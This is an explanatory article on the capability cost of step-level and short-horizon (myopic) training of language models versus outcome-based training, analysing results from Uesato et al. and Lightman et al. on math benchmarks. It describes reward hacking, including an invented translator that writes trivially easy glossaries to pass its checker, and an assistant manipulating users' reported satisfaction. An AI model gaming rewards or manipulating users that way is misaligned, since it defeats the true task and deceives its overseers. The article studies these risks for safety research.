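# What step-level and short-horizon training cost in capability: the measurements

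## The training targets and how a capability cost is measured

Developers can train an AI system to copy good work, to take steps that a supervisor marks as good, or to do whatever leads to a good final result. Training on final results rewards any behaviour that gets the result, including behaviour that nobody wanted. For that reason, many researchers in AI safety prefer feedback on individual steps, and some would go further and stop the reward for a later event from shaping earlier actions. Either restriction might make a system less able. Two early studies compared feedback on steps with feedback on final results, using mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found similar rates of wrong final answers with both kinds. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported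 that feedback on steps did better, and called this a "negative alignment tax".

### Policies, rewards and steps

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities produces a text. Repeating the process usually produces a different text, so the same model can make many attempts at one problem. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts, a *policy* is anything that picks an action based on what it observes. Uesato and colleagues treat a language model as a policy that observes the problem and the solution so far, and whose action is the next line. A *reward* is a number that grades an action or a whole attempt, and an *episode* is one attempt from start to finish.

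*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-horizon training, defines a *step* as ending wherever a reward arrives or the environment sends back something the policy could react to. By that definition, a line of algebra is a step if something grades it and otherwise only part of one.

When a task has a checkable answer, a short program can supply the reward. Otherwise, developers train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the grade. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank alternative outputs and trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Two designs are common for solutions with several steps. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final results and predicts whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. A process reward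 model (PRM) learns from labels on the steps and scores each step. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a solution a score of 0.82, and if one step drops to 0.3, the solution's score drops to 0.25.

A reward model is useful even if nobody trains the policy against it. In *best-of-N*, the policy writes N solutions, the reward model ranks them, and the system submits the top one. This doesn't change the policy, so a better best-of-N score is evidence of better selection. It does not show what would happen if the policy were trained against the same reward model.

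Reinforcement learning does change the policy, and a widely used recipe scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of G attempts, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G, and the *advantage* of attempt i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

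where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread. Training then makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of the others less likely. It caps the size of each update and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as it still is in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If two attempts in a group of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. In general, when a share p of the group is right, each right attempt gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p), which grows as right attempts become rarer. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides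 no training signal.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when a solution happens to reach the right number through a false step, the tokens in that step also get +1.73.

### From imitation to outcome training

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last updated in November 2026, describes the training after pretraining as a combination of fine-tuning on examples of good responses, adjustment to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Most finished systems are therefore trained with a mix of methods, whereas experiments on capability cost study the methods separately.

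*Imitation* trains a model to reproduce demonstrations that people or another model wrote. Uesato and colleagues trained their model to assign higher probability to the worked solutions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They count this as process-based because the demonstrations show every line of the solution and the model gets no feedback on whether its own attempts succeed.

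*Filtered sampling* trains the model on a selection of its own attempts. In one variant, Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem, discarded those with a wrong final answer, trained the model to imitate the rest, and repeated the cycle several times. The training step is imitation, but it still depends on results because the filter selects solutions by their final answers. The filter also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck despite bad reasoning.

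*Step-level supervision*, which many papers call process supervision, needs someone to read the solution. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that makes the right answer unreachable unless the solver undoes it. For Lightman and colleagues, labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and a positive step had to make progress as well as be correct. (A policy that earned full marks for true but idle statements could go on making them forever.)

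In approval of actions, the overseer forecasts how useful an action will be, rather than judging whether the step is correct, and does so before the action has had any consequences. Farquhar and colleagues allow almost any source for the forecast, including human ratings, AI judges and prediction markets, provided that the reward does not depend on the action's observed consequences.

*Outcome training*, finally, is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the final result and reaches every action that came before.

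Real designs often sit between these. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of an AI that advises on business decisions. An outcome-based version learns from returns, so it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based version imitates decisions that look good to a well-equipped human supervisor before the results are known. A hybrid imitates the supervisor but uses an opaque predictor of long-term returns to choose among options that look about equally good beforehand.

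### Where the safer targets come from

Paul Christiano described approval-direction in 2014, using an imagined agent, Arthur, and its overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to define a goal for the whole future, and a mistake in the setup should produce an unmotivated assistant more often than one that works against him. But Christiano noted that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if better moves were available.

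Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, brought a related idea to machine learning in April 2022 under the title "Supervise process, not outcomes". Their capability argument was that nobody can collect enough final results to train on for a thirty-year forecast or a question of public policy, so a developer has to break the task into short pieces that people can judge. Their safety argument was that a system never trained on an outcome measure has no incentive to game it. They conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it had already displaced more structured systems in vision and language processing. So they expected their method to do worse on tasks where results are easy to measure.

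The term for such a loss, "alignment tax", predates the experiments. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the tax by testing models of different sizes with and without a long prompt of polite, helpful and accurate conversations. On two sets of programming problems, the prompt made small models worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. Ouyang and colleagues found that after training on human preferences, their models did worse on some public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation. Mixing in updates from the original pretraining text recovered much of the loss.

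### Whose judgement, and how far back it travels

Arguments about process and outcome tend to run together two decisions that a developer can make separately. One is whose judgement the reward expresses: an overseer's opinion of the step, or the observed result. The other is how many earlier actions a reward can influence. Write rᵢ for the reward at step i and H for the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. Leaving out discounting, training then credits the action at step i with

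$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_{i+H-1}$$

Only the action's own reward counts when H = 1, which is called *myopic optimization*, while all later rewards count too when H is as long as the episode.

| | Reward counts only for its own step | Reward counts for all earlier steps too |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's judgement of the step | The PRM-based training of Uesato and colleagues: sample 96 candidates for the next line, keep the one the PRM scores highest, go on from there, then imitate the finished solution | Ordinary reinforcement learning on the scores of a PRM with human labels, where each line also gets the scores of the lines after it |
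| Observed result | A variant that Farquhar and colleagues tested, in which the approval for a single step depends on what the step led to | MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi from rewards in play, with the credit reaching back through the moves |

The upper left cell also contains MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

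The training horizon can change whether a step is rewarded or penalized, even when the grader and grades stay the same. In the version of GRPO with step rewards in *DeepSeekMath*, each token receives the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards. Suppose a four-line solution starts well and then goes wrong, with normalized step rewards of +0.5, +0.5, −1 and −1. The first line receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1, so training discourages a good opening because of what followed it. Myopic optimization would credit the same line with +0.5. The longer horizon has the advantage that it can teach a policy to avoid openings that tend to lead to errors, but it can also teach the policy to use an early step to make the grader score later steps more favorably.

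A method's name is also a poor guide to which row it belongs in. The DeepSeekMath team called their version process supervision, but they trained the reward model on data built by sampling continuations from a step and judging the step by whether they reach the right answer. These step scores are based on observed results, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude this kind of label from approval. The annotators who labelled steps for Uesato and colleagues could see the reference solution and the model's complete attempt, which is more information than pure foresight would allow.

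An experiment that compares the upper left cell with the lower right changes both things at once, so a difference in score could come from either.

Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. If the only reward comes at the end and nothing from the environment interrupts the text, the whole chain is a single step by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. A horizon of H = 1 then covers everything the model wrote, so outcome training on a one-shot mathematics problem is formally myopic. If the model runs a program halfway through and reads the output, there are two steps, and if a PRM grades every line, each line is a step. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that several steps with responses in between are usually harder to oversee than one step of similar length, though they add that a very long single step is also very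 hard to evaluate. A short horizon therefore offers little protection against what a model learns to do within one long stretch of reasoning.

### Capability cost and alignment tax

The *capability cost* of a training method is the score it gives up against outcome training when model, data and compute are the same:

$$C = S_{\text{outcome}} - S_{\text{method}}$$

If a model trained on outcomes solves 70 of 100 problems and a model trained with step-level supervision solves 66, the capability cost of step-level supervision is 4 percentage points. The capability cost of a safer method is called an alignment tax, and it is negative when the safer method also scores higher.

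Other writers define the alignment tax more broadly. The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* also counts developers' time and extra computing. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, a team lead on the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, separated lost performance, development expense, and delay before release. Of these, only lost performance is a capability cost.

The baseline matters as much as the definition. Askell and colleagues compared a model with and without their prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues compared a model before and after training on preferences. Neither used a model trained on outcomes for the same task as the baseline. A method can improve on the untrained model, which is a negative tax in the older sense, and still perform much worse than outcome training would have.

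Data is the hardest thing to hold equal. Checking the final answer costs almost nothing but yields only one bit of information per solution, while having a person read the solution line by line is expensive and reveals more. Lightman and colleagues narrowed this difference in information by labeling each solution only up to its first wrong step. For a correct solution, the two kinds of feedback then carry the same information, and for an incorrect one, the step labels add only the location of the first error. A fair comparison could use equal numbers of solutions, equal hours of human work or equal money, and a method can win on one of these and lose on another.

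Leike also proposed measuring lost performance as the extra computing the safer model needs at the time of use to catch up. If it always has to write two solutions and submit the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four extra attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 40 percent. A company can compare this figure with its bills, but the figure need not follow the gap in points. One extra sample may close a four-point gap where a model's successes are scattered, but no number of samples will close the gap on problems the model never solves. The method also needs something that can recognise the better solution, so it partly measures the quality of the reward model.

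### Which score counts

In mathematics the usual score is *final-answer accuracy*, the share of problems with the right final answer. Uesato and colleagues added *trace error*, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. They measured the two separately because anyone with an answer key can discard wrong answers but can't use the key to detect faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right and 8 of those 80 solutions contain a wrong step, its trace error is 10 percent and 72 solutions are sound. A second model with 78 right answers and 3 flawed solutions among them has 75 sound solutions. The second model is better for a tutoring program, but it would rank lower on final-answer accuracy alone.

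The same reversal can be much larger when a policy can influence its own grading. The *rewarded score* is what the training signal measures. The *true score* is how well the system does the intended task, by a measure not used in training.

A hypothetical model translates technical manuals in two steps. It first writes a glossary of terms that the translation must get right, then translates the manual. A checker passes the translation if every term in the glossary is translated correctly. Outcome training rewards both steps when the translation passes. The model learns to write glossaries of five easy words, which makes passing simple, and 96 in 100 manuals pass. A second copy of the model is trained myopically. An overseer rates each glossary by how useful it looks for the coming translation, and whether the translation later passes has no effect on how the model learns to write glossaries.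 Its glossaries are long and full of difficult terms, and only 84 in 100 manuals pass. Bilingual engineers then read all the translations and mark those they would be willing to use. Neither model is ever trained on the engineers' verdicts.

| Invented figures, per 100 manuals | Outcome training | Myopic training with approval | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded score (passes the checker) | 96 | 84 | 12 |
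| True score (engineers would use it) | 61 | 75 | −14 |

Myopic training, the safer method, scores 12 points lower than outcome training on the rewarded score but 14 points higher on the true score. The checker overstates the true score by 35 points after outcome training and by 9 after myopic training, so correcting for this turns the 12-point deficit into a 14-point lead (12 − (35 − 9) = −14). A measured deficit becomes a lead whenever it is smaller than the difference between the two overstatements. The outcome-trained model is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

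Farquhar and colleagues saw this pattern in a real experiment on programming tasks, where the myopically trained agent scored lower on the measured reward but did better on held-out tests. They do not expect every hidden difference to favour the short horizon. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder but that later proved brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance, so a policy trained only on human approval would never have learned to play it. This would have been a real loss of strength, because the rules of Go define winning exactly and the rewarded score is therefore the true score.

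## Grade-school word problems: the targets compared on one dataset

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of these training targets on a task in ordinary language. They trained copies of one pretrained 70-billion-parameter model in different ways on the same school arithmetic problems, then tested every copy on the same 1,319 problems. The two best copies got 12.7 and 12.9 percent of the final answers wrong, against 16.8 percent for the best earlier system. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, have since measured an error rate of 6.2 percent with a majority vote over eight attempts from a model a tenth the size. The 2022 comparison is still useful because it tested imitation, answer filtering and step labels on one model, and because one of its training methods used an optimization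 horizon of a single step.

### The problems and the training arms

The problems come from GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had people write for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle-school student could solve every one. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The steps give 8 dozen cookies, then 96 cookies, then 6 per person. Every problem has a written solution, and the final answer is a whole number, so a program can check it. Uesato and colleagues trained on 7,118 of the problems.

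They started the model off in two ways. In the *few-shot* start, the model saw five solved examples in its prompt and no other worked solutions. In the imitation start, it first learned to reproduce the written solutions to all the training problems. Some copies stopped there. The others went through up to five rounds of *expert iteration*, the repeated form of filtered sampling. The arms differ in how they select the attempts to imitate:

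- Answer filtering keeps complete solutions with the right final answer (from the imitation start, one per problem, at random).
- ORM selection keeps the one complete solution out of 96 that the ORM scores highest.
- PRM selection builds a solution line by line, each time keeping the candidate out of 96 that the PRM scores highest, and stops at an answer or after 15 lines.

PRM selection treats each line as its own episode, so the model still learns to write line three even if line seven turns out to be wrong. This was myopic optimization a little over two years before MONA. It falls short of MONA because the grader carries some information about outcomes. The PRM began as a copy of the ORM, and its annotators had the reference solution at hand.

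Uesato and colleagues illustrated the safety case for such a scheme with an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction and could do better by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Grade-school word problems involve no user to influence, so this experiment can measure only how much capability is lost with a short horizon, not how much manipulation is prevented.

The base model, the problems and the number of samples were the same throughout, but the labels differed. Drawing 96 candidates for every line takes about as much computing as drawing 96 whole solutions. Every arm trains the model to imitate selected attempts. None is outcome training in the full sense, because none also lowers the probability of bad attempts, which GRPO does. The capability losses below are therefore measured against answer filtering or ORM selection, and they might have been different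 against a stronger form of outcome training.

### Final answers

At test time a model can answer in one attempt by always taking its most likely next token, which is called *greedy decoding*. Uesato and colleagues mostly used 96 attempts instead. Without a reward model, they submitted the most common answer. With one, they weighted each attempt by the probability of correctness that the reward model gave it, and chose the answer with the largest total:

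$$f^* = \arg\max_f \sum_{i:\ \text{answer}(y_i)=f} p_i$$

From the attempts that reached this answer, they submitted the one with the highest score. This did about one point better than plain best-of-N.

| Training | Choice among 96 attempts | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%), with range | Right answer by sound steps, per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answer filtering | Majority | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 61 |
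| Imitation | Majority | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 69 |
| Imitation, answer filtering | Majority | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 70 |
| Few-shot, answer filtering | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 73 |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 81 |
| Imitation, answer filtering | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 83 |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 83 |
| Few-shot, ORM selection | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 81 |
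| Imitation, PRM selection | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 84 |
| Imitation, ORM selection | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 84 |

The last column multiplies the share of right answers by the share of those with no wrong step.

Imitation and answer filtering come out close, at 22.3 against 23.5 percent with majority voting and 14.8 against 16.6 with the ORM. The two best models differ by 0.2 points, which is two or three problems out of 1,319. To see which gaps mean anything, treat the test problems as a random draw from a larger supply of similar ones. A model that errs on a share p of n problems then has a standard error of

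$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model with 50 percent accuracy on 164 questions. For a model with a 12.8 percent error rate on 1,319 questions, it is 0.9 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 1.3 points if their errors are independent, so a gap has to reach roughly 2.6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. At error rates above 20 percent, the threshold is a little over 3 points.

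Neither gap between imitation and answer filtering is statistically significant, and the one between 12.7 and 12.9 percent is not close. The reward model has a clear effect: reranking by the ORM cuts the imitation model's error from 22.3 to 14.8 percent, a difference of five standard errors. From the few-shot start with majority voting, ORM selection also clearly beats answer filtering, at 18.8 against 23.8 percent. That comparison comes from a second set of results in the paper, which gives 23.8 where the first gives 23.5. The developers' search and selection methods had much more effect than whether the labels described steps or answers.

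The near-tie also depends on having 96 attempts. With greedy decoding, imitation alone gets 41.1 percent wrong and few-shot answer filtering 36.4. Expressed as capability costs, where a positive number means that the more process-based method does worse:

| Comparison | Greedy, one attempt | Majority of 96 | Vote weighted by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation against few-shot answer filtering | +4.7 (SE 1.9) | −1.2 (SE 1.6) | −1.8 (SE 1.4) |
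| PRM selection against ORM selection, both after imitation | +3.2 (SE 1.8) | −0.2 (SE 1.5) | +0.2 (SE 1.3) |

The 4.7-point difference is about two and a half standard errors, so a user who could run only one attempt per problem would have gotten measurably lower accuracy from pure imitation. A plausible reason is that expert iteration makes the model more likely to write the answers it already reaches fairly often, and voting over 96 attempts gives the imitation model much the same benefit without further training.

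The 3.2 points are the closest this study comes to a price for the one-step horizon. They fall just short of two standard errors, but the calculation assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, and copies of one model probably stumble over many of the same problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share q of the problems, and the gap is d, the standard error of the gap is

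$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}$$

If the errors were unrelated, q would be about 0.44. The 3.2-point gap exceeds two standard errors if q was below about 0.34. The published totals are not enough to determine whether the gap reflects a real loss, though some real loss seems more likely than not.

Even if the loss is real, the horizon may not be the cause. PRM selection changes the grader and the horizon together, and no arm applied the PRM to whole solutions or the ORM line by line during training. The loss could also come from too little variety among the candidates for each line. When Uesato and colleagues chose line by line at test time, errors rose by about 1 point with the PRM and 3 with the ORM. The first author went through failures and found that often all 96 candidates for a line made the same mistake, whereas whole solutions varied more. The same problem during training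 would produce poorer examples to learn from.

The standard errors for all the final-answer figures cover only the choice of test problems. The paper reports one result per arm, so we can't tell how much a second training run would have differed. For the arms with expert iteration, the team picked the best of the five rounds by error on the test problems themselves. If the five scores had varied independently, this selection would make those arms look about a point better relative to plain imitation. The real effect is probably smaller, since successive rounds resemble each other.

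The dataset also contains errors. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems were broken. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at about 5 percent, but its tally for a sample of 300 lists 26 badly written questions, or nearly 9 percent. Every arm faces the same bad questions, so they are unlikely to explain a gap between two arms, but they limit how much longer such a dataset can separate good models. By early 2025 leading models scored around 95 percent on GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting it.

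The ranking didn't hold on harder problems either. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the six versions that Uesato and colleagues tested all got between 63 and 68 percent wrong, and no two differed by as much as two standard errors.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The arms differ more in trace error. One problem says that Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and that he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The few-shot model with answer filtering correctly found six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the right answer, 12. (The team chose this example for being especially bad.)

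With majority voting, this model made at least one wrong step in 19.8 percent of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 11.4 percent for the imitation model. These trace error rates fell to 12.4 and 4.4 percent when the ORM selected among the attempts. Replacing answer filtering with ORM selection during training lowered the few-shot model's rate to 5.5 percent. The best ORM-trained model had a rate of 3.4 percent, and the best PRM-trained model 3.8 percent.

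Uesato and colleagues write that every model trained with reinforcement learning directly on final answers had a high trace error, 12.4 percent at best. Their results show this only for models that started from few-shot prompting. A model that was trained to imitate written solutions, then trained with answer filtering, had a trace error of 3.7 percent when an ORM chose its answers. Optimizing for answers did not damage the reasoning the model had learned from people. Without a reward model, answer filtering raised the imitation model's trace error from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, which is well within the noise.

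For each model, two annotators read 200 solutions with correct final answers, so 3.4 percent is about seven solutions. The range beside each figure runs from the share in which both annotators saw an error to the share in which at least one did. The annotators agreed on 87 percent of the solutions, but most solutions were sound, and annotators who usually say "correct" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 80 percent.

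The ranges for the 12.4 percent model (2.1 to 22.8) and the 3.4 percent model (0.0 to 6.8) overlap, but only if one model is counted strictly and the other leniently. Under the strict rule, the first model has about four flawed solutions and the second has none. Under the lenient rule, they have about 46 and 14. The first model has more under either rule, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The 0.4-point difference between the two best models is not meaningful.

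Trace error also seems to affect how well a system can pick which problems to leave unanswered. When the imitation model with a PRM declined the 30 percent of problems with the lowest reward scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1 percent to 2.7 percent on the rest, a factor of about five. For the few-shot model with answer filtering, the same rule cut errors by a factor of only three. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge confidence better when the steps are reliable, but they did not test this explanation.

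### Why a model trained on answers judged steps

An ORM scores a solution after every line, but its training target at every line is whether the final answer was correct. Uesato and colleagues compared an ORM's predictions with human step labels and with outcome labels on 913 steps from 162 solutions. The predictions agreed with the human labels 85 percent of the time and with the outcome labels, which the ORM was trained on, 77 percent of the time.

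The ORM agrees with the step labels more often than with its own outcome labels partly because it cannot foresee later mistakes. Suppose a solution has four correct lines and then a mistake. The outcome label marks every line as wrong, while the step labels mark the first four as correct. If a predictor that has read only two lines rates them as correct, it matches the step label and misses its own target. But the team repeated the comparison on the last line alone, where the whole solution is visible. There the two labels can differ only if the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong, and the ORM still agreed with the step labels more often. The ORM also reduced trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 percent. Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct answers, so a reward model that looked only at answers could not have reduced it this way.

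Their explanation is that the model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare. They also warned that arithmetic may be a special case. A wrong step in a word problem rarely leads to the right number, so checking the steps predicts the result well. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. An outcome-trained reward model could then learn to score the bad step highly.

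Later experiments support the finding and narrow it. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, trained ORMs on solutions from much smaller models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They point out that an ORM estimates how likely the model that wrote its training solutions is to succeed from a given step. If that model usually fails at division, the ORM gives a division problem a low score before anyone has made a mistake. On GSM8K, their ORMs judged 73 to 74 percent of steps correctly. Other models, trained to predict whether any of eight continuations from a step would reach the right answer, judged 79 to 81 percent correctly, though the test labels came from the same kind of sampling and may favour them. On a set of easier problems, the difference nearly vanished. On the harder MATH problems, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also found that ORM predictions were closer to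 step labels than to outcome labels, but its ORM scored 64.3 percent for accuracy on single steps, compared with 80.4 percent for a PRM.

Fan and colleagues give the clearest account of when the effect should appear. Their verifier writes out its reasoning before it judges a solution, and its reward depends only on whether it predicts the outcome correctly. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true correctness of the steps, R what the verifier knows before it reasons, and Z the reasoning it writes. They prove that

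$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning must contain about the steps. The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, the entropy corresponding to the verifier's error rate P_e, and the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after learning which steps are correct. In arithmetic the last term is close to zero, so a verifier that predicts outcomes well has to pick up information about the steps.

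On a test of locating the first wrong step in a solution, two older methods that learn from outcomes without written reasoning scored 45.3 and 41.5 out of 100, even with 197,000 training examples. The reasoning verifier scored 85.2 after training on 3,200 examples, up from 60.3 before. On tasks where an agent uses tools over several turns, the same training added 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. A tool-using agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which may leave no clearly wrong step to find.

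### How little the step labels could add

If the ORM was already judging steps, we would expect it to tie with the PRM, and the way Uesato and colleagues built their PRM made a tie even more likely. They had human labels for 9,856 steps, from 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, all problems where the imitation model's majority answer was wrong. They trained the ORM on 96 solutions to each training problem, about 680,000 in total. Because they had so little human data, they initialized the PRM from the trained ORM and trained it further at a low learning rate. Their PRM is therefore an ORM with a small correction, and its result does not show what step labels would achieve on their own.

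The correction lowered the imitation model's final-answer error from 14.8 to 14.1 percent, a difference of about half a standard error. This could mean that step labels add little, or that they helped a reasonable amount given that they covered only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues, who collected step labels on 75,000 solutions, took the second view and attributed the tie to the scale of the supervision.

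## Competition mathematics and the claim of a negative alignment tax

Six months after the grade-school comparison, OpenAI published a test with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a collection of competition problems on which the 2022 models had failed about two thirds of the pre-algebra questions. A process reward model picked a correct solution to 78.2 percent of the test problems, and an outcome reward model to 72.4 percent. The claim of a negative alignment tax comes from this result. Both figures measure how well a reward model picks among finished solutions, and the team never trained the model that wrote the solutions on either kind of feedback.

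### From step labels to a choice of answer

A single model, fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4, wrote every solution. The team prompted it with a few examples to solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with correct answers, and trained it on them for one pass to put each step on its own line. They then left it unchanged.

People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of a model's solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI released these labels as PRM800K. To get that many problems, OpenAI moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and kept 500 for testing.

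The team selected solutions for labelling instead of sampling them at random. Solutions with obvious errors do little to improve a reward model, so the team retrained the PRM several times during the collection and looked for solutions that it rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of them. Finding these solutions required an answer key, so even the step-labelled data depended partly on final answers.

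Because the PRM's score for a solution is the product of its step scores, it penalizes length as well as doubtful steps. A solution with twelve steps scored at 0.98 each gets 0.78, while one with four steps scored at 0.95 each gets 0.81. Scoring each solution by its weakest step would rank the longer one higher. The choice of scoring method seems to matter little in practice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found only marginal differences between the product, the minimum, the average and the last step's score in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*.

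The ORM was trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem. A program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. The ORM's score for a solution is its prediction at the last token.

### The lead of the PRM

The generator produced 1,860 solutions for each of the 500 test problems. The team also tested the reward models on questions from American school and contest exams released after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data.

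| Way of choosing | MATH, from 1,860 solutions (% right) | Recent exams, from 100 solutions (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| ORM | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Majority vote | 69.6 | 61.3 |

The PRM leads the ORM on MATH by 29 problems, or 5.8 points. If the two reward models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of that gap would be 2.7 points. Both models chose from the same solutions, so their errors overlap and the true standard error is probably smaller. The ORM's lead of 2.8 points over a majority vote is about one standard error.

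The PRM was ahead at every N, and its lead grew with N. Choosing from a larger pool is harder because the pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that looks excellent. If a reward model badly overrates one solution in 500, the chance that a pool contains such a solution is 2 percent for a pool of 10 and 98 percent for a pool of 1,860. The widening gap suggests that the PRM overrated fewer wrong solutions.

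The exam results, from 234 questions, are noisier but also favor the PRM. Most of its lead over the ORM came from the Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, and on all three the ORM did worse than majority voting (68.9 percent against 80.0 in calculus). On the contest questions, voting scored 32.8 percent, the ORM 49.1 and the PRM 53.2. Voting works poorly on hard problems. If a quarter of the attempts reach the right answer and a third give the same wrong one, extra samples only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A reward model can still succeed if it scores one of the correct solutions highest.

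### A model in place of the labellers

The two reward models were trained on very different data. The ORM's training set had roughly 1.2 million solutions, about 16 times as many as PRM800K, but the PRM's solutions were chosen to be instructive. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have skewed it because most of those solutions are wrong, and adding them to the ORM's randomly sampled solutions did not improve it. Some of the ORM's labels were also false, because they were based only on the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is bad.

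Repeating the human labelling under matched conditions would have cost too much. Lightman and colleagues instead used the finished PRM as the labeller for much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and three reward models learned from identical solutions with different labels:

- Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it rejected. It rejected a step when it put the chance of an error above 20 percent.
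- One label per solution from the large PRM, positive only if it accepted every step.
- One label per solution from checking the final answer.

In best-of-500 selection, step labels did best at every training set size, and whole-solution labels from the large PRM did better than answer checking. Step labels and whole-solution labels share a labeller and a standard of correctness, so the gap between them measures the benefit of marking where the first error is. The gap between whole-solution labels and answer checking measures the harm from accepting faulty solutions that happen to reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues think whole-solution labels are the fairer baseline, because they suspect such solutions are more common in MATH than they would be in other subjects, but they leave the choice to the reader.

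This is the paper's cleanest evidence that step labels train better selectors, but it doesn't show that human step labels would have the same advantage. The labels came from a neural network, and they may be easier for another network of similar design to learn than the judgements of many different people. The small PRM was also partly copying a much better PRM, and step labels pass on more of the better PRM's knowledge per solution. The arms had equal numbers of solutions, but their costs may have differed.

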